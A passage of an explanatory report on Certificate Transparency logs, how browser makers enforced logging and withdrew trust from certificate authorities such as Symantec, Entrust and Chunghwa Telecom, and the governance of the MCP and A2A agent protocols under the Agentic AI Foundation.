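Someone who broke into a certificate authority today and forged a Google certificate would have to log it publicly, because browsers would reject it without timestamps from the logs. Google could then find it in a log, probably within a day.

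### How a log proves what it contains

Each log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, here 32 bytes long, and changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. The log hashes every certificate, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. This top hash depends on every entry in the log. The operator signs and publishes a new top hash as the log grows.

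A log with four certificates, A, B, C and D, combines the fingerprints of A and B into a hash AB, those of C and D into CD, and then AB and CD into the top hash. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of D's fingerprint and the hash AB. The checker hashes C, combines the result with D's fingerprint to get CD, combines AB with CD, and compares the answer with the signed top hash. If they match, C is in the log.

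Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A log of about a billion entries has some 30 levels, since 2^30 is 1,073,741,824, so the proof needs 30 hashes:

30 × 32 = 960 bytes.

That is less than a kilobyte, for a log that may hold terabytes of data.

A consistency proof shows that today's log still contains everything that was in yesterday's. Suppose three certificates are added to the first four. The new top hash is the old top hash combined with a hash of the three new certificates. The operator supplies the hash of the new certificates, and anyone who kept the old top hash can combine the two and check the result against the new top hash. If the operator had altered or dropped any of the first four certificates, the result would not match. A consistency proof for a billion entries needs at most 31 hashes, according to Laurie and colleagues' formula.

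### How browser makers imposed logging

Certificate authorities had little reason to log certificates voluntarily, because logging added a step to every sale and exposed their mistakes. Grindal and colleagues found this argument in the minutes of a February 2014 Forum meeting, where Ryan Sleevi of Google said that logging was "certainly not in the interests of some CAs". *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (2018) reports that few certificates other than Google's and GoDaddy's appeared in the logs when the proposal came out. Some customers also had reason to object, because a log entry can reveal the name of an internal server.

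Members discussed logging in the Forum, but browser makers required it through their own policies, not through the Baseline Requirements. Google introduced its requirement in stages. Companies that bought the most expensive grade of certificate had their names displayed beside the web address, but from early 2015 Chrome did this only if the certificate had timestamps. Google had announced the change in September 2013, and most authorities waited until the last month before the deadline to comply.

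The next stage covered only Symantec, then the largest authority, which had issued a test certificate for google.com without Google's knowledge. Chrome began to demand timestamps on every certificate that Symantec issued after 1 June 2016. In July 2018 Chrome extended the rule to all authorities, for certificates issued after 30 April that year. Apple did the same for certificates issued after 15 October 2018, as Spann and Basile (2018) told the Forum in *Apple Program Updates*.

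### How much broke, and how much improved

Stark, Sleevi and colleagues measured the rollout with Chrome's usage data in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* In one week of early 2018, 63.2 per cent of encrypted connections already met Chrome's rule, although the browser required it for only about 15 per cent. By the start of September, a few weeks after the general rule took effect, Chrome required timestamps on 42.6 per cent of connections. Of those, 99.5 per cent complied, so about one in 470 of all encrypted connections failed to comply.

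Six of the eight authors worked at Google, which had proposed the system and was enforcing it. A bigger limitation is that the figures count traffic, so a popular site counts for far more than thousands of small ones. Of the ten sites that caused the most errors that September, eight were government sites, and none sent any timestamps.

Users clicked past 49 per cent of the warnings about missing timestamps, compared with 28 per cent of all certificate warnings that they could bypass. Some posted on Chrome's help forum that they had switched to another browser, where the site worked. A user shown a forged certificate could do the same, so the protection depends on other browsers requiring timestamps too.

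Stark and colleagues say the failure rate was low partly because a few dozen authorities changed their software, so millions of site owners got timestamps without knowing it. An earlier defence relied on each site owner to tell browsers which keys to accept. It was easy to get wrong, few sites adopted it, and Chrome decided to drop it.

Whether logging reduced the number of faulty certificates is harder to establish. Grindal and colleagues cite a measurement in which more than 12 per cent of certificates issued in 2012 contained errors, compared with 0.02 per cent in 2017. Most of that improvement can't be due to compulsory logging, because Chrome didn't require it of all certificate authorities until 2018. The Baseline Requirements and the move towards a few large, automated authorities are more likely causes. Logging clearly did let outsiders see the errors that remained.

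### Where the logs stand in 2026

All the major browsers now require certificates to be publicly logged. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, read the browsers' policies, tested the software, and found that Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave all enforce the requirement. In August 2023, Grindal and colleagues named only Google and Apple as requiring logs. In 2018, Firefox's version of the check was still switched off, and its developers doubted that it was worth the effort.

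Certificate logs became harder to run as the number of certificates grew. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. The databases behind its original logs had reached 7 to 10 terabytes for every six months of entries, and the logs cost nearly seven figures a year to run. Readers who tried to download everything sometimes overloaded the logs. Several important logs, including some run by other organizations, had also failed to add certificates within the promised 24 hours, which is grounds for a browser to stop trusting a log.

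The newer design, which the engineer Filippo Valsorda suggested in 2023, publishes the tree as ordinary files of 256 entries each. Any web server can deliver these files and caches can keep copies, so the operator no longer needs a database to answer each request. When a certificate arrives, the log holds it briefly, fixes its place in the tree, and only then returns the timestamp, so it makes no 24-hour promise that it could later break. Chrome allows these logs a delay of at most one minute, which shortens the time a forged certificate can go unseen.

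DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, announced that Chrome would accept timestamps from the new logs if at least one other timestamp came from a log of the old type. In November, in *Discussion: removal of one-6962-log requirement*, he proposed dropping that condition because Chrome by then accepted new-type logs from three operators. Let's Encrypt stopped adding to its old logs in December 2025 and now runs only the new kind.

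The monitoring service MerkleMap won't support the new design, so its customers will not see certificates that appear only in the new logs. Its *Static Certificate Transparency* explains the decision and disputes the cost figures. It calculates that, at Amazon's published rates, storing 20 terabytes costs $27,600 a year and the whole database should cost no more than $200,000. Aas attributes the cost more to the database and the large machines needed to serve readers than to storage, but he gives no breakdown, so the true cost is unclear. Even if MerkleMap is right about the money, the missed deadlines are reason enough for the change.

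Since June 2026, Google's Chrome Root Program has required authorities to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate, whatever the customer wants it for. Chrome already refused unlogged certificates, but authorities broke no rule by issuing them and could sell them for software that doesn't check timestamps.

This largely settles an old dispute over whether companies can keep server names out of the logs. Symantec once let customers remove most of the name from the copy of a certificate sent to the logs, an option meant for private internal addresses. In 2016 several popular public sites chose it by accident, and Chrome rejected their certificates. A company that wants to keep its server names private now has to run a private certificate authority or pick names that reveal nothing.

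### Who checks the logs

A log operator could cheat by issuing a timestamp for a certificate and never adding it to the log, or by showing one version of the log to the public and another to its victims. The proofs expose both, but only if somebody asks for them and compares the answers.

Browsers don't ask the log for a proof for each certificate, because the requests would tell the log operator which sites the user was visiting. Treitz and Künnemann modelled the system formally, using software that searches for attacks, and showed that without further checks it can identify the guilty party only if the log is honest. Chrome removes the need for that assumption by sending timestamps from some users, with their agreement, to Google, which checks a random selection of them against the logs. Google also makes the browser and operates logs.

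Outside checks have caught failures in the logs too. In February 2017 an outage at Amazon's cloud service led a log run by the company Venafi to restore itself from an outdated backup and publish two contradictory histories. Monitoring software written by an outside researcher detected the contradiction, and Chrome stopped accepting the log's later timestamps. This affected an estimated 2,000 certificates at most, and Stark and colleagues credit vigilant monitoring and quick reporting with helping to limit the harm. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Chrome's security engineers now run their own monitor and expect logs to be available 99 per cent of the time.

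Treitz and Künnemann count only seven trusted log operators in Chrome and in Firefox, and eight in Safari. To hide a certificate, a forger would need at least two operators to collude or be breached, which is much harder than breaching one of dozens of certificate authorities. But with so few operators, a failure at one or two could affect many sites. In early 2018, 458 of the 10,000 most popular sites would have needed new timestamps if Chrome had disqualified one pair of logs, one run by Google and the other by Symantec.

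Google has unusual influence over certificate logs. Until April 2022, its policy required at least one timestamp from a log that Google operated (O'Brien, 2022, *Chrome CT Policy Update*). Mozilla still sends log operators to apply through Google's program, though it keeps the right to reject a log (Ben Wilson, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*). Google also forbids other applications to use Chrome's log list to enforce logging, because some broke when Google updated the list. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means the makers of other software must maintain their own lists, as Apple does, or do without.

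### What a log can't show

A log records a forged certificate only after the authority has issued it, so an attacker can use the certificate at least until someone checks the log. Laurie and colleagues wrote in 2013 that a log's timestamp shows that the domain's owner has had a chance to notice the certificate. The owner may not have checked, or the authority may have refused to act. Google monitors the logs for its own domain names, but a small shop probably has no monitor.

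A log entry does not record how a site's owner behaves, so a swindler with a valid certificate for his own domain looks the same in the logs as an honest owner. At most, a bank that searches the logs may find a newly certified name that resembles its own. Logs of agent tools would have the same limit.

There are also smaller gaps. A copy of Chrome stops enforcing the rule if its list of logs hasn't been updated for 70 days, so that old installations don't reject certificates from logs missing from their lists. The logs are also not permanent, because operators close them after the certificates in them have expired. When Rick Roos (2026) announced in *Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs* that DigiCert would switch off several, Valsorda asked him to save copies of some for a public archive that already held the others.

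### Audits and incident reports

Browser makers rely on auditors to check what certificates can't show, such as how an authority guards its keys. Chrome's policy requires a full audit of each authority at least once a year, with no gaps, from the creation of its signing key until the key is destroyed or the authority leaves the root store. Auditors use one of two published sets of criteria, WebTrust or a European standard. Google can order extra audits, for example to confirm that an authority has fixed a fault.

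Audits are thorough but slow, and they review past conduct. In the summer of 2026, HARICA issued certificates against its own policy for a month before an outsider pointed it out. A yearly audit might not have caught this until much later. Mozilla evidently thinks auditors and the public need more information. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) introduced a root policy, in force since 1 July, that aims to make authorities' operations easier to understand and audit.

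The third source of evidence is the authority's own account of its failures. Chrome's policy requires every authority to report all incidents, however harmless they seem, on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. The report must explain the incident in enough detail for outsiders to judge it. If the authority then misses a deadline for fixing the problem, such as revoking the affected certificates, it must file a second report about the delay.

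Some of these reports are about paperwork. In August 2026 a Let's Encrypt engineer reported that the organization's policy document lacked a promise to follow Chrome's rules, a sentence Google had required since 15 June. The team had listed the requirement as a task but missed the date. The omission put nobody at risk, but routinely reporting small faults gives browser makers a record by which to judge an authority when a large one occurs, and lets other authorities check whether they have made the same mistake.

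Self-reporting depends on certificate authorities being candid, which DigiNotar was not. Public logs make it riskier for an authority to stay silent about a wrongly issued certificate, because a competitor or researcher may find it first. The authority then has to explain both why it issued the certificate and why it didn't report it.

### Why revocation still matters

Public logs help people discover a wrongly issued certificate, but logging does not cancel it. Its timestamps remain valid, and a browser that checked only those would accept the certificate until it expired. Laurie and colleagues assumed from the start that the domain's owner would ask the authority to revoke it. Grindal and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that logging has made revocation lists "largely obsolete" for dealing with wrongly issued certificates.

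The rules still assume that revocation matters. Chrome's policy treats prompt revocation as part of the response to an incident, and in January 2026 the CA/Browser Forum voted on ending the remaining use of the weak SHA-1 function in certificates and revocation lists.

Revocation remains the weakest step, for the same reasons of speed and privacy that drove browser makers towards short certificate lifetimes. Stapling is a partial remedy. The website regularly collects a signed statement from the authority that its certificate is still good and sends it with the certificate, so the browser doesn't have to ask the authority. This helps honest sites, but an impostor with a stolen key can leave the statement out, so stapling stops impostors only if the browser requires one.

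## How browsers withdraw trust from a certificate authority

Revocation cancels one certificate at a time. When an authority makes too many mistakes, or handles them badly, a browser maker can stop trusting the authority itself, a step practitioners call distrust. The browser maker either deletes the authority's roots from its root store or keeps them with a restriction. Either way, the authority can no longer sell certificates that work for every visitor.

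Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days because somebody was using its forged certificates. In the best-known cases since then, they withdrew trust without any break-in, because an authority kept breaking the rules after promising to improve.

### From an incident report to a software update

A case usually begins on Bugzilla, where the authority reports its own fault or responds to someone else's report. Anyone may ask questions there, and the authority's answers can harm it more than the original fault. According to Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, browser makers usually act when an authority gives shallow explanations, repeats its own or others' mistakes, or fails to make promised changes, and rarely over a single incident. Authorities also harm themselves by arguing that a breach of the rules had no effect on security.

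Mozilla handles the next stage mostly in public. It lists the incidents, gives the authority a deadline to explain them and propose remedies, takes comments on its mailing list and announces a decision. Google held a public discussion before it acted against Symantec in 2017, but announced its later decisions on Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock without one.

Google decides whether to keep an authority's roots in Chrome by weighing their value to users against the risk of trusting them. The Chrome Root Program measures value mainly by whether the authority is issuing website certificates, sites across the internet are serving them, and Chrome is relying on them to secure connections. Trusting any authority carries risk because it can vouch for any site, and a bad record adds to that risk. Google publishes no formula for weighing the two, so the decision is a judgement. It probably favours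 large authorities, because a small one has little value by this measure and fewer faults are enough to outweigh it.

Once Google has decided, it can carry out the change quickly. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that Chrome can update its root store without updating the whole browser. Most copies get the new root store within 24 hours of its release, and users don't have to do anything. Google normally releases an update about once a quarter, but it can do so at any time. Chrome on the iPhone is an exception because Apple's rules prevent it from using its own root store.

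### The cut-off date

Deleting a root breaks every site that depends on it. Site owners must rush to find another supplier, and users see so many warnings that they learn to ignore them. Google now usually avoids this by leaving the root in the store and attaching a cut-off date to it. It first did so in 2024 with GLOBALTRUST 2020, a root belonging to a small European authority, according to Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024).

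The method relies on signed timestamps from public logs. When a certificate comes from a restricted root, Chrome checks its earliest timestamp. If that timestamp falls on or before the cut-off date, Chrome accepts the certificate until it expires. Otherwise, it shows a full-page warning.

Suppose the cut-off is 31 July. A shop whose certificate was logged on 30 July notices nothing, and its owner switches to a different authority when the certificate expires and has to be replaced anyway. Another shop that buys from the same authority on 1 August sees the warning as soon as it tests its site, and can replace the certificate at once. The authority loses future sales without its existing customers being disrupted.

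Chrome uses the logs' timestamps because an authority can backdate a certificate, but Mozilla relies on the certificate's issue date. In *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* (2024), Andrew Ayer, founder of the monitoring service SSLMate, saw almost no security value in Mozilla's version, partly because Firefox did not yet require logging and a backdated certificate could stay hidden. He thought its real purpose was to retire an authority gently. Any certificate dated before the cut-off, even a backdated one, has to expire within the maximum lifetime after that date, and the browser maker can then delete the root without breaking any sites. For Entrust, Mozilla's cut-off was 30 November 2024 and the maximum lifetime was 398 days, so the root could be deleted after 2 January 2026. Under the limit that begins in March 2029, the wait would be 47 days.

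Browsers can stop trusting only the certificates that an authority issues after a set date. This suits a careless authority whose old certificates are probably sound. It would not have helped against DigiNotar, whose forged certificates already existed when the browser makers found out about them.

A cut-off date also works only in software that supports it. Many programs other than browsers, such as mail servers and command-line tools, use copies of Mozilla's root list, and the usual format for those copies can't include one. Ayer surveyed the main distributors before the Entrust cut-off and found that most would ignore the date, so their users' software would keep accepting new Entrust certificates. Some would drop the roots and reject the old certificates too. He advised Entrust's customers to replace their certificates early if programs other than browsers connected to their servers.

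### Symantec

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, one of Symantec's brands, issued a one-day precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, reported that Google found it in the public logs, that it came from Symantec's internal testing, and that they had no reason to think users had been at risk. It was an Extended Validation precertificate, the most expensive grade and the only one for which Chrome then required logging, so a cheaper test certificate might never have been discovered.

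Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google's staff searched the logs and found more in "a few minutes of work", according to Ryan Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*. Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered, for a total of 2,645. Google's response was fairly mild. Besides the logging rule that took effect in June 2016, it ordered an outside audit and asked Symantec to explain why it had missed the other certificates.

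In January 2017 a post on Mozilla's mailing list drew attention to more doubtful certificates. Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its systems without supervising them properly. In March Google's Ryan Sleevi wrote that the number of certificates in question had grown from 127 to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec called this "exaggerated and misleading" and said that the number was 127, according to iTnews' *Symantec slams Google's TLS cert penalty measures*. The figures probably differ because Symantec counted certificates it had identified as faulty, while Google included all those whose checks it could no longer rely on. Google's count is more useful for a browser, which has to decide whether to accept a certificate without knowing if anyone checked it properly.

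Google couldn't treat Symantec as Mozilla had treated DigiNotar. Symantec's certificates made up more than 30 per cent of all valid ones in January 2015, and in Firefox they accounted for 42 per cent of certificate checks, though a few busy sites inflated that figure. Symantec had also bought some of the oldest authorities, whose roots were among the few that old devices recognised. Sleevi therefore proposed to tighten the rules in steps. Over six releases, Chrome would reduce the maximum lifetime it accepted for Symantec certificates from 33 months to nine. For at least a year, it would also stop showing the company names of Symantec's customers beside their web addresses.

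The final plan came out in July, after four months of public argument. Gervase Markham (2017), in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*, passed it on to Mozilla's list. It dropped the shrinking lifetimes in favour of two dates:

- From April 2018, Chrome would reject Symantec's certificates issued before June 2016. These were the riskiest, because Symantec had not had to log them.
- From October 2018, it would reject everything from Symantec's old systems.

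Google picked April 2018 partly because many companies freeze changes to their systems at the end of the year. Some owners had to replace their certificates twice, because a replacement that Symantec issued from its old systems in 2017 would fail in October 2018.

Symantec was to have another authority issue its certificates while it rebuilt its own systems. It chose DigiCert, then decided to sell DigiCert its whole certificate business, according to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome applied the last step of the distrust to a small share of users first, then to all of them over several weeks. By then more than three years had passed since the google.com certificate.

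Markham had wanted Firefox to reject the older certificates starting in December 2017. But if Firefox went first, its users would be the first to see broken sites, and he wrote that Mozilla would accept Google's date unless it decided otherwise within days. Mozilla accepted it. Apple and Microsoft did not publicly announce their plans, which Sleevi said was their usual practice, so Google could not easily predict whether a site that failed in Chrome would still work in Safari or Edge.

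Google had put the proposal through its public process for changes to web features, but in the end it skipped the formal approval step and described the matter "more as a product-level decision". The discussion changed the plan, but Google still made the decision as the owner of the product.

### Entrust

Entrust was one of the oldest certificate authorities, and its faults were mostly small. It once put "NA" in the state or province field on 395 certificates for a large international organisation, and it named the wrong jurisdiction on 322 others. Ristić thought automatic checks before issuance could have prevented such errors. The more serious problem was Entrust's reluctance to revoke the faulty certificates on time. In one case it missed the deadline after eight customers objected to quick replacement, some because of year-end freezes.

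It had been in similar trouble in 2020, when it used a weaker hash function than Mozilla's policy required and at first decided to let the faulty certificates run until they expired. After criticism it revoked them and promised never again to decide against revocation, to plan to meet the deadlines, and to recommend automatic renewal to its customers.

In spring 2024 Entrust misread the rules for the highest grade of certificate and then knowingly kept issuing faulty ones. In May Mozilla published a letter that listed the incidents and gave Entrust until 7 June to explain them. Mozilla called the original errors "relatively minor" and put most of the blame on what Entrust had done afterwards.

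Entrust submitted its report on time, but people on the list criticized it. Mike Shaver, a regular there, complained that Entrust had listed a "change control board" as a completed improvement without explaining what the board would decide or how anyone could measure its work. He compared the report with Entrust's 2020 promises and found several repeated almost word for word. Others pointed out that Entrust charged extra for the automatic renewal it had promised to encourage.

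One participant replied that prices were none of Mozilla's business and that unhappy customers could leave. Shaver answered that an authority's main duty is to web users, not its own customers, and someone else doubted that shareholders would agree or that the law would support this. Shaver was right about how the system works, since browsers trust authorities for users' sake. But users don't pay authorities, so without the threat of removal, an authority would have little commercial reason to put them first.

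Google acted before Mozilla had finished, announcing on 27 June 2024 that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Google first set the cut-off for 31 October, then moved it to 11 November to coincide with the release of Chrome 131. The decision also covered AffirmTrust, formerly a separate authority.

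Mozilla followed on 31 July, when Ben Wilson (2024) wrote in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from the ones it had broken. Mozilla set its cutoff at 30 November and Apple at 15 November. DigiCert notes that Apple's ban also covered certificates for email, timestamping and brand logos. DigiCert's list of companies that acted does not include Microsoft. Shaver asked Wilson why Mozilla had not adopted Google's date, since a site owner who tested a new certificate in one browser could wrongly conclude that it worked in all of them.

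Entrust first tried to stay in the market by partnering with another certificate authority, SSL.com. Entrust would vet applicants, while SSL.com would check their domains, issue the certificates and take responsibility for any incidents. Mozilla supported this plan. But in January 2025, Entrust announced that it had sold its public certificate business to Sectigo (Entrust, 2025). Sectigo (2025) reports that more than half a million certificates had moved to its systems by September. Entrust still sells identity and data-security products.

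Despite the threat of distrust, Entrust broke the rules for years after its 2020 promises and lost nothing until 2024. Distrust did get its customers to switch suppliers, and few sites broke in browsers.

### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

On 30 May 2025 Google announced that Chrome 139 would reject certificates issued by Chunghwa Telecom or Netlock if their earliest log timestamp was later than 31 July. Netlock is a Hungarian authority, and Chunghwa Telecom is Taiwan's largest telecoms company, which also ran the authority that issued certificates for government websites.

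Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) attributes the decision to "patterns of concerning behavior observed over the past year". It says both companies had broken promises and made no measurable progress, but it names no particular incident, so readers had to search Bugzilla to learn what Chunghwa had done wrong. Mozilla had given Entrust a numbered list of bug reports.

In 2024 Chunghwa misread a new version of the Baseline Requirements and issued more than 6,450 government certificates with the wrong permitted uses. Jing and Li report in *Google cuts trust in Chunghwa Telecom's certificates* that it could not revoke them all within the required five days because too many agencies depended on them. They also report that Mozilla considered removing the company that year but did not do so.

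The Chrome Root Program's notice to the authorities, *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025), also required both companies to keep following Google's policy until their roots left the store. If they didn't, Google could remove the roots sooner. Without that threat, an authority about to lose its business has little reason to be careful.

Chunghwa said that it had missed policy deadlines, but that its certificates had no technical flaws, its keys had not leaked, and its operations complied with Taiwan's Electronic Signature Act. Focus Taiwan reported that a digital ministry official agreed there were "no security concerns" and blamed the company's management. All this may well be true, but Google was applying its own policy, so compliance with Taiwanese law was no defence. The Control Yuan, a government watchdog, later investigated, and its *調查報告* ("Investigation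 Report") mentions suspected technical problems as well as managerial ones.

Government sites were partly ready. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' press notice *The Government had Proactively Deploys Dual Certificate Mechanism* says that the ministry knew of the decision in advance and had been adding certificates from other authorities since March. Chunghwa renewed many customers' certificates before the cut-off so they would last as long as possible, and stopped issuing new ones on 1 August.

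Chunghwa could have gone on selling certificates, since Safari and Edge still accepted them, but Chrome had nearly 60 per cent of the Taiwanese market. Few site owners would pay for a certificate that produced a warning for more than half their visitors. Netlock's position differed slightly because Apple had already stopped trusting one of its roots from November 2024, according to CyberMaterial's *Chrome To Distrust Two More CA Certificates*.

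Chunghwa's chairman apologised in June 2025 and promised to regain Chrome's trust by March 2026. The target looked ambitious because the company probably had to apply like a newcomer, and Google asks newcomers for a full audit that should cover at least 180 days. An audit period that began when Chunghwa stopped issuing, on 1 August, would have ended in late January. Then on 5 February Google published a new version of its policy, which required any application already at the review stage to go back to the applicant for another check. Neither Google nor Chunghwa seems to have announced a return by the end of March, so the company probably missed its target.

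No browser maker appears to have distrusted a certificate authority as punishment in 2026. Google and Mozilla still use cut-off dates, but for maintenance so routine that a cut-off no longer implies misconduct. Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from three of DigiCert's roots on 1 July because DigiCert had also used them for signing software, and Google now wants roots that serve only websites. DigiCert had done nothing wrong and moved its customers to newer roots. Mozilla has been retiring old roots because they predate many of its current requirements.

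### Why the threat works

Symantec and Entrust sold their certificate businesses, and Chunghwa stopped issuing certificates, all without an order from a court or regulator. Six conditions seem to give browser makers the power to bring about such exits, though none held perfectly in these cases.

The threat to withdraw trust depends most basically on the user's software refusing untrusted certificates by default. When a site uses one of Entrust's new certificates, Chrome shows a warning, and the site owner has to deal with the consequences. The threat is weaker where the default is different, as with the mail servers and command-line tools that would go on accepting those certificates. Anyone who controls a device can also change the default. Since Chrome 127, companies have been able to override a cut-off for their own staff by installing the authority's root themselves. Grindal and colleagues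 describe a more sinister case in Kazakhstan, where the government used its control of the national telecoms company to make people install a root that let it spy on them.

A few root programs reach nearly everybody. Grindal and colleagues put the combined share of Apple, Google and Microsoft at 89 per cent of browser use on phones and 90 per cent on desktops. The Chunghwa case suggests that the programs don't have to agree on withdrawing trust if one of them is large enough. Mozilla, with far fewer users, was reluctant to move against Symantec before Google did.

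The public web is the most valuable market for certificate authorities. They can sell certificates for private networks without any browser's approval, but an online shop needs a certificate that strangers' browsers accept. Even so, distrust hurts a certificate business more than it hurts the company that owns it. DigiNotar sold only certificates and went bankrupt, while Entrust, Symantec and Chunghwa had other products. Grindal and colleagues cite estimates that the whole commercial market was worth only about $160 million in 2023, so a large parent company may not care much about its share. A buyer can't count on inheriting an authority's place in the root store, because under Chrome's policy trust does not pass automatically with a sale.

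Withdrawing trust is easier because subscribers can switch authorities at little cost. Certificates from different authorities do the same job, and Let's Encrypt issues them for free. But subscribers need enough notice. Taiwan's ministry had months to prepare, whereas Chunghwa had earlier failed to replace 6,450 government certificates in five days. Symantec's customers with old devices also had few other authorities to choose from. The cut-off date makes switching easier because owners can wait until they next renew, and shorter certificate lifetimes will make those renewals come sooner.

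Browser makers need to be able to tell when an authority has broken a rule. Public logs made this easy for Symantec's test certificates, and anyone could see on Bugzilla that Entrust was revoking certificates late. Finding out how Symantec supervised its partners was much harder and took more than a month of questions. Evidence also doesn't guarantee action. Everything needed to judge Entrust's 2020 promises was public, but browser makers still waited four years. Without evidence, though, they could hardly have justified removing a company that denied doing anything wrong.

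Finally, a gatekeeper should gain little from excluding anyone. Grindal and colleagues see no commercial motive for unfair exclusions. That view fits Mozilla better than Google, which issues certificates itself. Exclusion also has a downside for a browser maker, because its users encounter the broken sites, and Google took steps to limit the damage in all these cases. The obvious commercial winners were DigiCert and Sectigo, which bought their rivals' businesses and don't make browsers.

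## Who controls the agent protocols

Anthropic and Google each wrote an agent protocol and then gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. Both protocols now belong to its fund for agent projects, the AAIF, where eight companies hold nearly all the votes. A smaller group within each project decides what the specification contains, and neither that group nor the fund can do much about a product that ignores the specification.

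### How the protocols changed hands

In July 2025, while Anthropic still ran MCP, the project published its first formal rules, which set up a hierarchy of maintainers and a process for proposing changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

The AAIF launched on 9 December 2025 with three projects. Anthropic contributed MCP, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a software project. Block, a payments company, contributed goose, a program that runs agents.

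On 23 June 2025, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) announced that Google was handing over A2A and would develop it with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Two months later, IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A. The project stayed in the Linux Foundation's general portfolio until August 2026, when it moved into the AAIF (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). MCP and A2A remain separate projects with separate rules.

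Anthropic and Google gave up some control over their protocols. MCP is now legally part of LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company that sets the policy on who may use the MCP name. Contributors keep the copyright in their work but license it for anyone to use and change, so neither company could take its protocol back.

### Eight companies and everyone else

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) sells membership in tiers, and votes depend on the tier. According to its price list, platinum membership costs $350,000 and is limited to eight companies. All eight places have been taken since the launch, by AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold membership costs $200,000, and silver costs between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on the number of employees. Universities, non-profits and government bodies can join free as associates. These prices exclude Linux Foundation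 membership, which silver members must have first, so a start-up with fewer than 100 staff that hasn't joined yet pays $10,000 in all.

The governing board controls the budget and makes the final decision on new projects. Each platinum member appoints one person to it, and the gold members together elect one. Silver and associate members have no seat. In August 2026 the foundation had 247 members, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026). Eight of them filled eight of the nine seats, and the gold members among the other 239 elected the ninth. The board still has nine seats, although membership has grown since then.

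David Nalley of AWS chairs the Agentic AI Foundation's governing board and also sits on the board of the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt. Zhong Wu of Shopify holds the gold seat. The foundation's *Governing Board* page lists nobody from Block, which apparently had not filled its seat when the page was written.

In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026) described Wu's arrival as strengthening the foundation's "inclusive, community-driven governance". That is generous, because Wu speaks for dozens of companies with different interests. The foundation had 18 gold members at its launch, and at least 18 more had joined by February.

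A second body, the Technical Committee, screens projects that want to join. It has eight seats, one for each platinum company and none for gold members. A new project needs the votes of more than half the committee before it goes to the board. Outsiders can watch the meetings but can't vote.

Other members can join working groups on subjects such as identity, security and agents that buy things. The Agentic AI Foundation cites these groups as evidence that every member has a voice, since members can chair them and propose new ones. A small company can use the groups to present its ideas to the people who decide, but the groups produce only proposals to the board or the Technical Committee.

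The foundation has been quick to admit projects. In September 2026 its chief technology officer, Surtani (2026), announced easier entry for young projects, because the old rules had required wide use in production. In October four more projects joined, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba, bringing the total to ten (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*).

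### The three-year veto

The AAIF's charter sets a three-year "startup period" during which any platinum member that has contributed a project can veto charter amendments, new rules or policies, an increase in the platinum limit, or the approval of another project. Bucknall and colleagues found no comparable provision in two other Linux Foundation funds. If the three years run from the launch, the veto expires in December 2028.

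Anthropic, Block and OpenAI have this power, but it is unclear whether Google does. Google is a platinum member and created A2A, so on the general description it should have gained a veto when A2A joined. But Bucknall and colleagues name only the other three, even though their paper records A2A's arrival. They may have been thinking only of the founders. Or Google may not count as A2A's contributor, because it had given A2A to the Linux Foundation six months before the AAIF existed. The October projects don't raise the same question, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had a veto, and Alibaba and Hugging Face are not platinum members.

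The veto protects the foundation's structure more than the protocols, whose text is not on the list. For example, if the silver members asked for a board seat, Anthropic alone could block the change until the period ended. The veto's effect so far is harder to judge, because a proposal that is sure to fail may never reach a vote. None of the three blocked A2A, but this was an easy test, since A2A does a different job from any of their own projects.

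### How MCP makes decisions

Under the governance rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have the final say and can veto any decision by the other maintainers. Below them, six core maintainers steer the specification and meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. Ordinary maintainers look after particular parts of the project, such as the developer kits, and the core maintainers can overrule them.

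The lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol appoint and remove the core maintainers, and nobody can remove a lead maintainer for bad decisions. The protocol's rules on roles describe the position as "held for life". A lead maintainer may step down, as Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's inventors, has done. The remaining lead maintainer then chooses the successor. If none remains, the core maintainers choose one by majority vote within 30 days.

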